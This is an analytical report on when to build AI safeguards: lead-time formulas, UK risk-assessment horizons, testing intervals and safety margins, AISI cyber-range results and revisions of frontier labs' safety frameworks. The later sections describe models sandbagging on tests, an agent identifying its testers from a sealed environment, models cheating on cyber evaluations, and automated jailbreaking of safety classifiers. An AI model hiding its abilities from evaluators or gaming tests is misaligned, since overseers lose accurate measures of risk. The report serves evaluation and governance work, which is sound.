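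The tolerance for being late should depend on the loss that lateness would cause. Starting a year earlier is worthwhile if the extra cost is less than that loss multiplied by the reduction in the chance of being late. In the example, starting today instead of next year cuts the chance by about 11 percentage points. If being late would cost £100 million, the organisation could reasonably spend up to about £11 million more to start today.

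### How long safeguards take

Laws are slow to make. The European Union took more than three years to pass its AI Act, which the Centre for Future Generations expects to be difficult to amend (*The closing window for AI governance*). Once a law has passed, companies need more time to comply. Voluntary technical guidance can be quicker. Version 1.0 of NIST's framework took eighteen months from the first request for comments.

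Training specialists can take longer than either. A government would need about five years to turn new graduates into evaluators as experienced as the professionals in METR's tests, though it could hire some from companies sooner.

The lead time for protecting a frontier model against state-backed hackers is harder to estimate. They would want its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them can run the model. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, listed how to stop dangerous groups from stealing weights among the questions that still needed well-grounded answers. When part of a safeguard is still a research problem, its lead time includes the research, so a planner should use a range of values for L. Karnofsky thinks that mature risk management for AI as a whole could take decades, as it did in other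 industries.

An organisation can lose years before it starts to build defences against a known risk, as the UK's pandemic planning shows. In 2016 the government rehearsed an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus and a coronavirus outbreak in Exercise Alice. The Cygnus report concluded that the country could not cope with a severe pandemic, and the lessons of Alice included the need for protective equipment and plans for community testing. COVID-19 arrived at least three years later. *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), a House of Lords committee report, found that the government had still not carried out the central lessons of Cygnus. One participant in the exercise told the committee that the Brexit referendum and its aftermath had left little will to do so. In March 2020 the UK had too little testing capacity and stopped community testing.

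A longer horizon would not have fixed this. The government had ranked a pandemic among its most serious security risks for a decade. Three years of warning might have been enough for much of the work, but officials used up most of that time before it began.

The evidence is thinner for AI crises. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) wrote a set of crisis scenarios and judged whether a government could use various powers and services quickly enough in each. In the vast majority of cases, it could do so only if it had prepared beforehand. Existing institutions were more useful against AI-assisted biological and cyber attacks than against a loss of control over an AI system. The team rated only 13 of its 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and treats the results as tentative. The ratings also don't show how long the preparation would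 take.

### The horizons that governments use

The UK has argued publicly for years about how far ahead its national risk assessment should look. The National Security Risk Assessment is a classified list of the most serious risks to the country, and the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the latest public version. The assessment's 2019 edition covered more than 130 risks that could feasibly cause serious harm within two years, according to *Building resilience*, the Royal Academy of Engineering's review of its methods. A new edition came out every two years. The longest lead time an assessment can reliably serve is its horizon minus the time between editions (H − R), which here was 2 − 2 = 0 years, so ministers could count on timely warning only for safeguards they could put in place immediately.

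The assessment also had a minimum likelihood for including a risk. According to a method paper released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), officials generally needed evidence of at least a 1-in-100,000 chance that the event would happen in the next year. For an attack, they could instead show that someone had the intent and capability to carry it out and that the country was vulnerable.

That threshold is low enough for many AI risks to meet, and Mengesha and colleagues point out that some forecasts put them well above it. The evidence requirement is harder to meet, and officials could defer a risk to a later review because they had too little evidence to assess it. The alternative test for attacks doesn't help with capability milestones either, because nobody has the capability to carry out an attack that depends on something no AI can yet do.

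Roger Hargreaves, who directed the government's civil emergencies unit, defended the two-year limit before the Lords committee. He said that a shorter time frame allows a more nuanced account of each risk, while a longer one brings more uncertainty. Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, disagreed: "If you take a two-year outlook, you get the wrong answer." Hargreaves was right that likelihood scores are less reliable for more distant risks. But a planner deciding when to start preparing can work with a rough estimate of the earliest date a risk could arrive, and a two-year assessment doesn't provide one for risks more than two years away.

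The committee recommended a longer time frame, according to CSER, a Cambridge research centre on extreme risks. In a debate on the committee's report, the astronomer Martin Rees argued that two years was too short for threats that grow every year, such as engineered pandemics and large cyberattacks. He suggested planning perhaps 20 years ahead (Hansard, *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate*, 2023). The minister, Baroness Neville-Rolfe, replied that the main focus was on the next five years (Hansard, *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)*, 2023).

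*A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains that the UK government now assesses accidents and natural hazards over five years but malicious risks over two, because malicious threats can change much more quickly. Mengesha and colleagues criticise the two-year limit as if it still covered all risks. Their criticism still applies to attacks, which include many of the AI dangers that worry governments most.

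Fast change is a good reason to review malicious risks often, but it doesn't make defences quicker to build. If the government reviewed these risks continuously, a two-year horizon would give enough warning to build defences that take up to two years. With a review only every two years, the period covered by one assessment ends just as the next is due, so the same horizon can't be relied on to give enough warning for any defence that takes time to build.

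| Assessment | How far it looks | Longest lead time it serves on a two-year cycle |
|---|---|---|
| UK national assessment, 2019 | 2 years | None |
| UK national assessment, 2026: malicious risks | 2 years | None |
| UK national assessment, 2026: other sudden risks | 5 years | 3 years |
| English health security assessment, 2026 | 5 years | 3 years |
| NIST and ISO risk guidance | No set number of years | Depends on the user |

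The health figure comes from UKHSA's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026), which the national public health agency published in June.

The UK treats the evolving impact of AI separately, as a chronic risk. Chronic risks are long-term problems, such as climate change, that gradually erode the economy, security or way of life. Officials examine them in the government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*. They must also show how chronic risks make sudden emergencies worse, so AI enters the national register indirectly, for instance by making cyberattacks faster and easier. Treating AI as a chronic risk suits its gradual spread through workplaces better than it suits a capability milestone, which may change the danger within weeks. The government research project *Resilience to long-term trends and transitions to 2050* could have covered more distant changes, but it has paused before entering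 a new phase.

Energy companies look much further ahead. The Royal Academy of Engineering describes scenarios that run to 2100 at Shell and to 2050 at Britain's electricity system operator. Both companies use them for long-term decisions, such as where to invest in the power network.

General risk guidance lets its users choose how far ahead to look. In their survey of earlier guidance, Barrett and colleagues quote no horizon in years from NIST, ISO or the draft EU AI Act. In its general standard on risk management, ISO tells organisations to consider time-related factors. NIST comes closest to reasoning from lead times in its 2012 guide to information security, where it says that an assessment behind a policy decision must stay relevant for a long time because policies can be slow to change. An assessment for one security fix may be relevant only until the product's next release.

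### Why look further than the next review

One argument for longer horizons is that early choices constrain later ones. Barrett and colleagues suggest that developers consider installing off-switches in data centres before they deploy a model, or even before they train it. A company that waits may have to install them while the data centre is running a model it already needs to stop. Similarly, a developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall the copies. But precautions can also constrain later choices. Karnofsky notes that giving an agency the power to make rules is hard to reverse, so a poor early law can restrict later choices as much as the lack of one.

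The argument also requires that some safeguards cannot be hurried. A hospital can hire more programmers to write access controls sooner, and AI agents may help them, but a parliament still has to consult, debate and vote. The Royal Academy of Engineering recognised this difference when it proposed that planners pay less attention to how likely a risk is and more to how well prepared they are. It kept a role for likelihood where an organisation cannot scale up its response quickly, because such an organisation must choose in advance what to build.

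Finally, starting early has to be cheap compared with the loss it prevents. The House of Lords committee says that prevention costs significantly less than response, but that governments have little incentive to pay for it. For any one risk, though, the cost of prevention is certain and the disaster may never come, so a planner has to compare that cost with the loss multiplied by the chance of avoiding it. A small team that drafts emergency powers will usually be worth the money on this basis, but a stockpile that needs replacing every few years may not be.

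The start-date formula applies fully when a safeguard meets all three conditions. If the safeguard is quick to build, or costs nearly as much as the harm it would prevent, there is little reason to start building it years ahead.

### Objections and replies

**Distant risks are speculative.** Karnofsky accepts much of this. Researchers have no future AI systems to study and no incident statistics from which to estimate how often they would cause harm. But good evidence may appear only after dangerous systems exist, so an organisation that waits for it accepts the risk in the meantime. (Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and has financial exposure to both Anthropic and OpenAI.)

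The start-date formula is vulnerable to this objection because it relies on the early end of the forecast, where forecasters have little evidence. A manager can check how much the exact 10th percentile affects the decision. With a three-year lead time and a 10% tolerance, the latest start date has already passed if that percentile is less than three years away, so the decision is to start now whether it is one year away or two and a half.

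**Long horizons draw attention from present harms.** Attention is limited, and a focus on one imagined disaster can crowd out others. Oliver Letwin, a former minister, told the House of Lords committee that "monomaniacal attention on pandemic flu" was part of the problem with COVID-19. After Exercise Cygnus, however, urgent current business crowded out preparation.

Much early work is also useful today. The hospital's access controls, for example, would also protect patients from present-day intruders and mistakes. Barrett and colleagues add that catastrophes often fall hardest on disadvantaged people, so preventing them is partly a matter of fairness. Some preparations have no present benefit and compete for money and staff with work on present harms. Managers should compare the two openly in the budget, weighing cost against expected loss in both cases.

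**Early work may be wasted.** Influenza topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that the preparations did not account for a disease spread by people without symptoms. The Centre for Future Generations worries that the EU's AI Act was premature and may tie institutions to a course that doesn't match how AI develops.

Even a well-chosen safeguard may go unused for years. In the earlier example, a safeguard started in time for a 10% tolerance would be ready two years from now, and there is an even chance that the milestone would come at least four years after that. The organisation would have to maintain the safeguard all that time, and it might be obsolete when the milestone came.

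Karnofsky argues that organisations should release rough commitments early and revise them often, as software companies do with products. This wastes less effort because each version takes little work. The approach suits a company's own policy better than a law, since every change to a law can start a new political fight. For governments, Karnofsky suggests steps that are easier to correct, such as creating an institute that publishes advice but cannot enforce it, or passing a law that makes companies publish their risk practices but leaves the details to them.

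**Long-range planning still matters if AI progress is very fast.** Faster progress brings q(e) closer but leaves many lead times unchanged, so the latest start dates move earlier. A detailed five-year schedule would probably not survive very fast progress, though. The Centre for Future Generations warns that if AI speeds up its own development, governance frameworks could be obsolete within months of taking effect.

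The objection is strongest for the slowest safeguards. In the last section's invented forecast, agents had a 90% chance of finishing month-long tasks by early February 2028. If work began in November 2026 on a safeguard that takes two years to build, it would be ready on time only in the slowest case, which had a 10% probability. The safeguard might still be worth building, because the danger continues after the milestone and a late safeguard can prevent some of the harm. Even so, a manager who expects fast progress should move money towards safeguards that take months, and accept weaker protection if nothing stronger would be ready in time.

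### What can safely wait

An organisation can put off a preparation until its next review, R years away, if starting then would still be early enough. The work would finish in R + L years, so waiting keeps the chance of being late within the tolerance only if q(e) is at least R + L years away. This applies the horizon rule to each preparation separately.

Suppose the hospital reviews its risks every year and estimates a 10% chance that the prescribing version will arrive within two years. The hospital accepts a 10% chance of being late. The lead times below are invented.

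| Preparation | Lead time | Lead time plus one year | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write staff instructions for the new version | 1 month | 1.1 years | Wait |
| Add a contract term requiring notice of new abilities | 6 months | 1.5 years | Can wait, but worth doing now |
| Build access controls | 2 years | 3 years | Start today |
| Train a specialist in-house | 3 years | 4 years | Already late, so hire one |

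The staff instructions are better written later because their content depends on how the new version works. The same goes for exact test scores in a company's policy and technical details in regulations, provided that someone already has the authority and staff to fill them in. The contract term could wait too, but adding it now takes little effort and would give the hospital earlier warning of everything else on the list.

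Before postponing anything, the hospital should ask whether a short lead time would stay short if many hospitals acted at once. It may now be able to hire a specialist within three months, but that could take much longer if every hospital that uses the same supplier starts looking in the same week.

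## Testing often enough, with a safety margin

The start dates in the last section depend on a forecast of when a milestone will arrive. An if-then commitment replaces that forecast with a test of whether the capability exists yet.

The speed of progress still matters, because a test measures a model's ability only on the day of the test. The company's models may improve before the next test, and may keep improving while staff interpret a worrying result and decide what to do. The company therefore sets the test to trigger at a level of ability below the one it judges dangerous. The gap between these levels is the safety margin, and it must be large enough to cover all the improvement between two tests and during the response.

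### Fitting growth into the margin

Anthropic (2023) set both a testing interval and a safety margin in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy made if-then commitments. If a model showed certain dangerous abilities, Anthropic would not deploy it or train more powerful ones until certain safeguards were in place. Staff would test for those abilities after every fourfold rise in effective compute. They would aim for a sixfold margin, larger than the interval between tests, so that training could safely continue while the tests ran. Anthropic has since dropped both figures, but they illustrate how the testing interval and the margin work together.

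Suppose a company tests at every I-fold rise in effective compute, its effective compute grows G-fold a year, its response takes T years and its margin is M-fold. In the worst case, a model falls just short of the trigger at one test. Effective compute then grows I-fold before the next test and by a further factor of G^T during the response. It stays below the dangerous level if

I × G^T ≤ M, so T ≤ log(M/I) / log(G)

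With the 2023 figures, M/I is 6/4, which leaves room for only 1.5-fold growth during the response. The table shows how long that growth takes. Its last column uses a twofold interval, which Anthropic mentioned as an option for more dangerous models.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Time between fourfold tests | Response time left, fourfold tests | Response time left, twofold tests |
|---|---|---|---|
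| 4-fold | 12 months | 3.5 months | 9.5 months |
| 10-fold | 7.2 months | 2.1 months | 5.7 months |
| 30-fold | 4.9 months | 1.4 months | 3.9 months |

Doubling the rate of progress halves the response time, whatever the safety margin. A footnote to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version in force since July, describes a rise from 9-fold to 81-fold growth a year as a doubling. Under the 2023 rule, that would cut the response time from 2.2 months to 1.1. METR estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before, which suggests that a change of this size is realistic.

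These times assume that growth is even through the year, but compute grows much faster within a single training run. In a 90-day run at a steady pace, tests at each fourfold increase in compute might fall on days 5, 20 and 80. If the model falls just short of the trigger on day 5 and reaches it on day 20, it will use up the remaining 1.5-fold safety margin by day 30. Staff therefore have ten days to finish the test, read the results and stop the run.

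In Anthropic's 2023 policy, the main response to an alarm was to stop training. If the company already had the safeguards for the next level, staff had to activate them before training continued. Otherwise, they had to pause training and check whether the alarm was false. If the model really was close to the dangerous level, training would stay paused until the safeguards were ready. If it had already passed that level, staff would lock down its weights at once and executives would consider deleting them.

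A pause stops most of the growth, so a company that pauses can take as long as it needs to build the safeguards. A company that will not pause needs a margin large enough to cover all the growth that happens while it builds them. With a test at every fourfold increase and growth of 10-fold a year, a safeguard that takes two years to build would need a margin of 4 × 10² = 400-fold. Models with hardly any sign of the dangerous ability would trigger a threshold that low. So even a company that tests often needs to start early on safeguards that take a long time to build.

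### From a margin in compute to a pass mark

Testers see a score, so they have to convert a margin in compute into a trigger score. They can do this with the hypothetical curve from the section on forecasting, on which every tenfold increase in compute triples the odds of a correct answer. A sixfold increase therefore multiplies the odds by about 2.35. If the company judges a score of 50% dangerous, a sixfold margin puts the trigger at about 30%. A model that scores just under 30% at one test would score about 45% at the next, after compute has grown fourfold.

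Whether the safety margin is large enough depends on how the odds rise with compute. If they rose in direct proportion, a model at just under 30% would reach the dangerous level of 50% after compute grew 2.3-fold, well before the next test. Staff would discover this only at that test. Anthropic asked its staff to forecast each model's capabilities before training, but only to inform executives and the board.

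### Testing by compute, by calendar or by event

Testing at compute intervals adjusts to the speed of progress, because the next test comes sooner when compute grows faster. But it can miss improvements that need little or no new training, such as better tools or prompts. In 2023 Anthropic suggested estimating effective compute from measures such as how well a model predicts text. Better tools would not change that measure, so Anthropic also tested every three months.

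If tests are scheduled D years apart, the time left for the response, in years, is log(M)/log(G) − D, where M is the safety margin and G is the yearly growth factor. With steady growth and a sixfold margin, testing every three months leaves 12.5 months at 4-fold yearly growth and 3.3 months at 30-fold. Testing every six months leaves 9.5 months at 4-fold growth but only about ten days at 30-fold. At 36-fold growth, models would use up the whole margin between two six-monthly tests, so a fixed schedule that leaves ample time when progress is moderate can leave none when it is fast.

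In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between its scheduled tests from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led its teams to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing and better methods. It also dropped the sixfold margin, saying the science of testing was too immature to support a precise figure, and asked instead for informal estimates of how further scaling and research would change a model's results. The current policy has no compute interval. Anthropic now publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It must also do a separate analysis when certain events occur in between, such as the public release of a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed.

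Anthropic had good reason to distrust the figure of six for its safety margin. But its models still become more capable between reports and while the company is responding, and without a stated margin outsiders can't check whether a six-month interval is short enough. If Anthropic published a rough range and the reasoning behind it, they could try to check.

Event-based tests work best when the event is easy to see. If the hospital tests every new version of its chatbot before patients use it, the chatbot can't become more capable between tests, as long as the supplier never changes the model without notice. Anthropic's rule is harder to apply because someone first has to judge whether a model is "significantly more capable", and that judgement depends on testing.

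Barrett and colleagues would instead limit the size of each step by capping the increase in training compute at threefold. If effective compute also rose threefold in each step, a sixfold margin would leave room for a further doubling, which gives 3.6 months to respond if effective compute grows 10-fold a year. But the cap does not cover gains from better algorithms. If algorithms also became three times as efficient between two models, effective compute would grow ninefold in one step and exceed the sixfold margin before anyone ran a test. A limit on training compute is easier to verify than one on effective compute, since an inspector can count chips and hours, but it would have to tighten as algorithms improved.

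### Choosing the safeguards before training

The safety margin has less to cover if a company does part of its response in advance. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers work out before training which safeguards a model will need. The developer starts with a risk tolerance, such as a chance of at most 10% a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. It then sets paired thresholds for a risk indicator, such as a score on certain tasks, and a control indicator, which measures how well the safeguards work. If a model reaches the risk threshold before the safeguards reach theirs, development stops until they do.

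A developer can survey experts to link test scores to harm. For example, it might ask them which tasks a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large company by ten percentage points. It would then use those tasks as the test.

Here is an example with invented figures. Experts estimate that a model scoring 40%, with no safeguards, would create a 20% yearly chance of damage to infrastructure. To meet the 10% tolerance, safeguards must prevent at least half of that risk. The developer uses its scaling curve to predict that its next model will score 70%. The experts estimate that a model with that score would create a 50% yearly chance of damage without safeguards, so its safeguards must prevent at least four-fifths of the risk (50% × 0.2 = 10%). The developer learns this before training starts, so it can improve the safeguards during the months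 of training. Afterwards it has to measure the real score and check for dangers that the experts missed.

This approach also needs a forecast, but of a score instead of a date, and the test remains as a check on it. The weakest figures are the experts' probabilities, which nobody can verify against a record of past disasters. Campos and colleagues also concede that developers have few safeguards against the gravest risks. A developer may therefore be able to meet its risk tolerance only by limiting what the model can do.

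To catch surprises, the framework includes open-ended red-teaming, in which experts probe a model for dangers that are not on any list. One example of a surprise is growth in how much text a model can read at once. A model that learned little biology in training might still help make a biological weapon if its user supplied the relevant papers, so the developer would have to revise its original estimate of risk.

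### The UK's simulated networks

The AI Security Institute, a UK government research body, has published unusually detailed results from a series of increasingly hard tests. It builds simulated company networks, known as cyber ranges, and checks whether a model can take them over without human help.

One cyber range, The Last Ones, is a small corporate network. A full attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Staff had given the model access to the network and told it to attack. The network had no active defenders, and the model paid no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. The institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended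 networks once inside, but that the test could not show whether it could attack well-defended ones.

It also warned that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to show differences between the strongest models, and began building harder ones. The most difficult, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. The network has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its builders did not deliberately leave a way in, so a model has to find one.

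On 1 December, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models beat Zero Energy in every completed run. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. The paper's table also includes Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an attack on industrial control systems.

| Range | Model | Completed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
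| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure problem, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

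The test conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off their cyber safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Switching off safeguards is reasonable in a capability test, since someone who steals a model's weights can often train its refusals away cheaply. The lack of defenders and the head start are more serious limitations, because they leave it unclear how often the models would succeed against a company whose staff were trying to stop them.

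Even so, the models passed the first time the institute tested them on Zero Energy. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that staff had expected the range to remain unbeaten for much longer. Models went from their first success on the small, weak network to a perfect record on the hardened one in about seven months.

### Abilities that jump

A move from no successes to a perfect record looks like a sudden jump, which no safety margin can absorb unless the next test comes very soon. Part of such a jump may come from counting only complete attacks, which can make steady improvement in each step look sudden. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and a model must get every one right on the first try. At 90% reliability per step, it completes the attack about 3% of the time, and ten attempts would probably all fail. At 99% per step, it succeeds 72% of the time.

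A company can get earlier warning by counting how many steps of a test attack a model completes, not just whether it finishes. Before any model had finished the 32-step attack in The Last Ones, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing 16 steps on average. Mythos Preview averaged 22.

Some capabilities rise steeply even when measured on a graded scale. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reports testing GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on challenges involving real software and hardware. Success rose from 14% to 63% on the easy challenges, about a tenfold increase in the odds, and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones. Neither model solved any in the top category. Earlier in the year, the AI Security Institute had counted the gains of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 among the largest jumps in cyber capability since its testing began. When capabilities can rise this fast, a company needs a wider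 safety margin or shorter steps between tests, and it should bring the next test forward after a steep rise.

### Ability that a test misses

A test that understates a model's ability uses up part of the safety margin before any further growth. Under Anthropic's 2023 figures, a test that missed the equivalent of a twofold increase in effective compute would shrink the margin from sixfold to threefold. Models could then pass the dangerous level before the next test, which is due after a fourfold increase.

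Tests often understate what a model can do because they limit its computing power. A model that can write more while it works can try more approaches, and the AI Security Institute has found that success on cyber tasks keeps rising as models are allowed more tokens, the word fragments they read and write. In a set of shorter tasks, the institute deliberately limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. This limit makes old and new results comparable, but the institute acknowledges in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that it understates what the newest models can do. On its simulated networks, the institute allowed up to 100 million tokens and expected recent models to do better still with more. A company that uses a capped test to decide on safeguards should also run an uncapped version.

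A model may also refuse a dangerous task that it could perform, which leads testers to miss the ability. Anthropic warned about these false negatives in 2023. It wanted its testers to draw out a model's abilities nearly as well as anyone could, so that they would not underestimate what someone who stole the weights could do. Its later policy asked testers to match the effort expected of a real attacker. Testers can miss an ability if they run too few attempts, too. A model with a true success rate of 26% will fail ten attempts in a row about one time in twenty.

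A model's abilities can also grow after it has been tested. The newer version of Mythos Preview in the table doubled the first version's successes on The Last Ones and completed a range that the first version could not. The AI Security Institute concluded that large gains do not always require a new model release. A company that tested each model only at launch would have missed this gain.

A model that recognises a test could hold back on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2023 Anthropic warned that a more advanced model might hide its capabilities under some kinds of testing. It acknowledges in its current policy that AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute described an agent that identified the institute by name and inferred the identity of one of its human operators from inside a supposedly sealed test environment.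 The agent didn't necessarily use that knowledge to hide anything, but it had information that a sandbagging model would need.

Widening the safety margin does little against sandbagging, because a model that deliberately fails tests can understate its ability by any amount. Testers need other evidence, such as what the model does in ordinary use and whether further training suddenly restores the missing ability. Models can also inflate their scores by cheating. The AI Security Institute found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so a high score may reflect a shortcut that would not work on a real target. Staff have to read records of the model's work before they can trust a low or high score, which leaves less time to respond.

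### Tests that run out

Tests also stop being useful when models get too good at them. By May 2026, the institute's set of shorter cyber tasks contained only six that would take an expert eight hours or more, the longest taking 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with the token limit. GPT-5.5 completed five reliably under the limit, and the sixth after staff removed the limit. Without the limit, models succeeded so often that the institute could no longer calculate how long a task they could handle.

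An exhausted test can still show that a model has passed a threshold, but it can't show how far the model is from the next one. The company no longer knows how much of its safety margin remains, so relying on the last measured distance would be unsafe. It would do better to assume that the model has crossed the next threshold until a harder test or other good evidence suggests otherwise. In 2024 Anthropic adopted a similar burden of proof, requiring its staff to make the case that a model was far enough from a threshold instead of relying on tests chosen in advance.

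That makes harder tests valuable, but like other safeguards, they take time to build. In February 2026 the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. Even without the faster progress of later models, that length would slightly more than double in the five months it took to build Zero Energy. If a new test took as long to build and had to stay useful for a year afterwards, its hardest tasks would need to be about twelve times as long as the tasks models could complete when work began.

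## What companies did as models approached their thresholds

When Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, language models were little more than chat programs, and most of the policy's promises were about models that did not exist yet. OpenAI published a similar document, the Preparedness Framework, that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. By 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had models at or near some of their thresholds, and both began rewriting their rules.

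### How the frameworks provide for unknown capabilities

Anthropic originally grouped its safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels. It described levels 2 and 3 in detail but, as Anthropic later explained, left level 4 and above largely undefined until it better understood what such models could do. It promised to define the tests for each level by the time it built models at the level below. In March 2025 it dropped that promise because dangerous abilities did not emerge in neat groups. It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards.

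The latest version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), sets out what a developer should be able to argue convincingly for each threshold, rather than listing controls for future levels. One example is that small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. Such a requirement can cover an attack nobody foresaw, but it leaves a lot to judgement, and Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different views of what good risk assessment is.

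OpenAI uses two levels: a model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. When OpenAI published the second version of its framework in April 2025, it had not yet worked out the safeguards for the Critical level, so it wrote that it would halt development of any model that reached that level until it had worked them out. The framework also listed abilities that OpenAI was studying but had not set thresholds for.

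Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The company sets an alert score for its tests below each level, much like the safety margins described in the last section. It called the first version of its framework exploratory and has added levels as new concerns came up. The September 2025 revision, for instance, added one for models that could manipulate people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale.

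| Company | Versions | Provision for abilities not yet defined |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Nine from September 2023 to July 2026 | Developers must argue that the risk is contained |
| OpenAI | December 2023 and April 2025, with a rewrite announced in August 2026 | Halt at the Critical level until safeguards exist |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024, February 2025 and September 2025 | Alert scores below each level, and new levels at each revision |

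Anthropic has been revising its Responsible Scaling Policy more often. It took thirteen months to replace the first version, but issued five versions between late February and early July 2026.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still contained the company's original promise not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, split this promise into two parts. The first lists the safeguards Anthropic plans to provide whatever its competitors do. The second recommends stronger safeguards for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to adopting alone.

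Anthropic said its thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected, and that its models had approached some of them without clearly passing them. In biology, the models passed most of the quick tests, so staff could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that it was high. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous too, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

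The company had also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act, but governments had moved slowly. Finally, it doubted that it could build the strongest safeguards without help. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

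Anthropic has dropped some promises to delay but still makes others. One applies when it is about to develop a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses its threshold for automated AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. It will then hold back development and release until it can argue that the risk is contained. Another applies when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay if necessary to match their safety.

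These promises do not cover what may be the most likely situation, a close race in which at least one competitor has weak safeguards. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider a pause in cases outside the promises, but it would be free to decide against one.

### One goal from setting to completion

The rewrite also introduced the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety projects with target dates. Anthropic grades its own progress and does not treat the dates as binding. It hopes publishing the roadmap will help staff finish work that competes with commercial priorities.

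The archive of Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) contains the full history of a project to test the company's safeguards. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that screen questions and answers, to stop its models from helping with biological weapons. It pays outsiders through a bug bounty to find jailbreaks, which are ways around these classifiers. On 19 February 2026, it set a goal of developing, by 1 January 2027, an in-house method at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all the bounty hunters combined. It was only moderately confident of success because the goal depended on research.

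Staff built an automated system and compared it with bounties that ran between April and September. Across 24 contests, covering eight questions for each of three generations of filters, the system beat the best human submission in 23 and matched it in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months. Anthropic recorded the goal as complete on 6 October, seven and a half months after setting it and almost three months early.

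The goal was useful because Anthropic said in advance how it would judge success. But Anthropic also judged the result itself, and it has not yet published the detailed account it promised. The original goal covered filters for both chemical and biological weapons, while the reported comparison used only the biological filters.

Anthropic also changed other goals. It had planned to finish a study of how its work would run under extreme security by May, but moved the deadline to September so that staff could concentrate on more urgent security improvements. It largely met the new deadline, but left out the physical security controls it had planned to include. It also retired a goal about keeping its model Claude in line with its published principles, having done most of the work but tested its own safety arguments less extensively than it intended. Anyone can see these changes because the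 company keeps the old wording and dates beside the new ones.

The upcoming dates in Anthropic's roadmap are its most useful part for an organisation that has to plan around lead times. By 1 January 2027, Anthropic aims to finish a project called "eyes on everything", which would create complete records of all critical AI development inside the company and use AI to search them for sabotage, theft and other security threats. A broad programme to harden its systems against theft and tampering runs until July 2027. In the same roadmap, Anthropic (2026) estimated that AI might automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams "as soon as early 2027".

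### A threshold met before any model met it

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. The disclosure was in *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed with the US securities regulator before its first public sale of shares. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

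A company can meet this threshold in two ways under Anthropic's definition. It may have models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Alternatively, AI progress may have undergone a "dramatic acceleration", which has several conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to improve at double the earlier rate. The new rate must be twice what it would expect without much help from AI, and twice the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help.
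- Automation of research or engineering could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling.
- If the trend continued, progress would probably accelerate even more.

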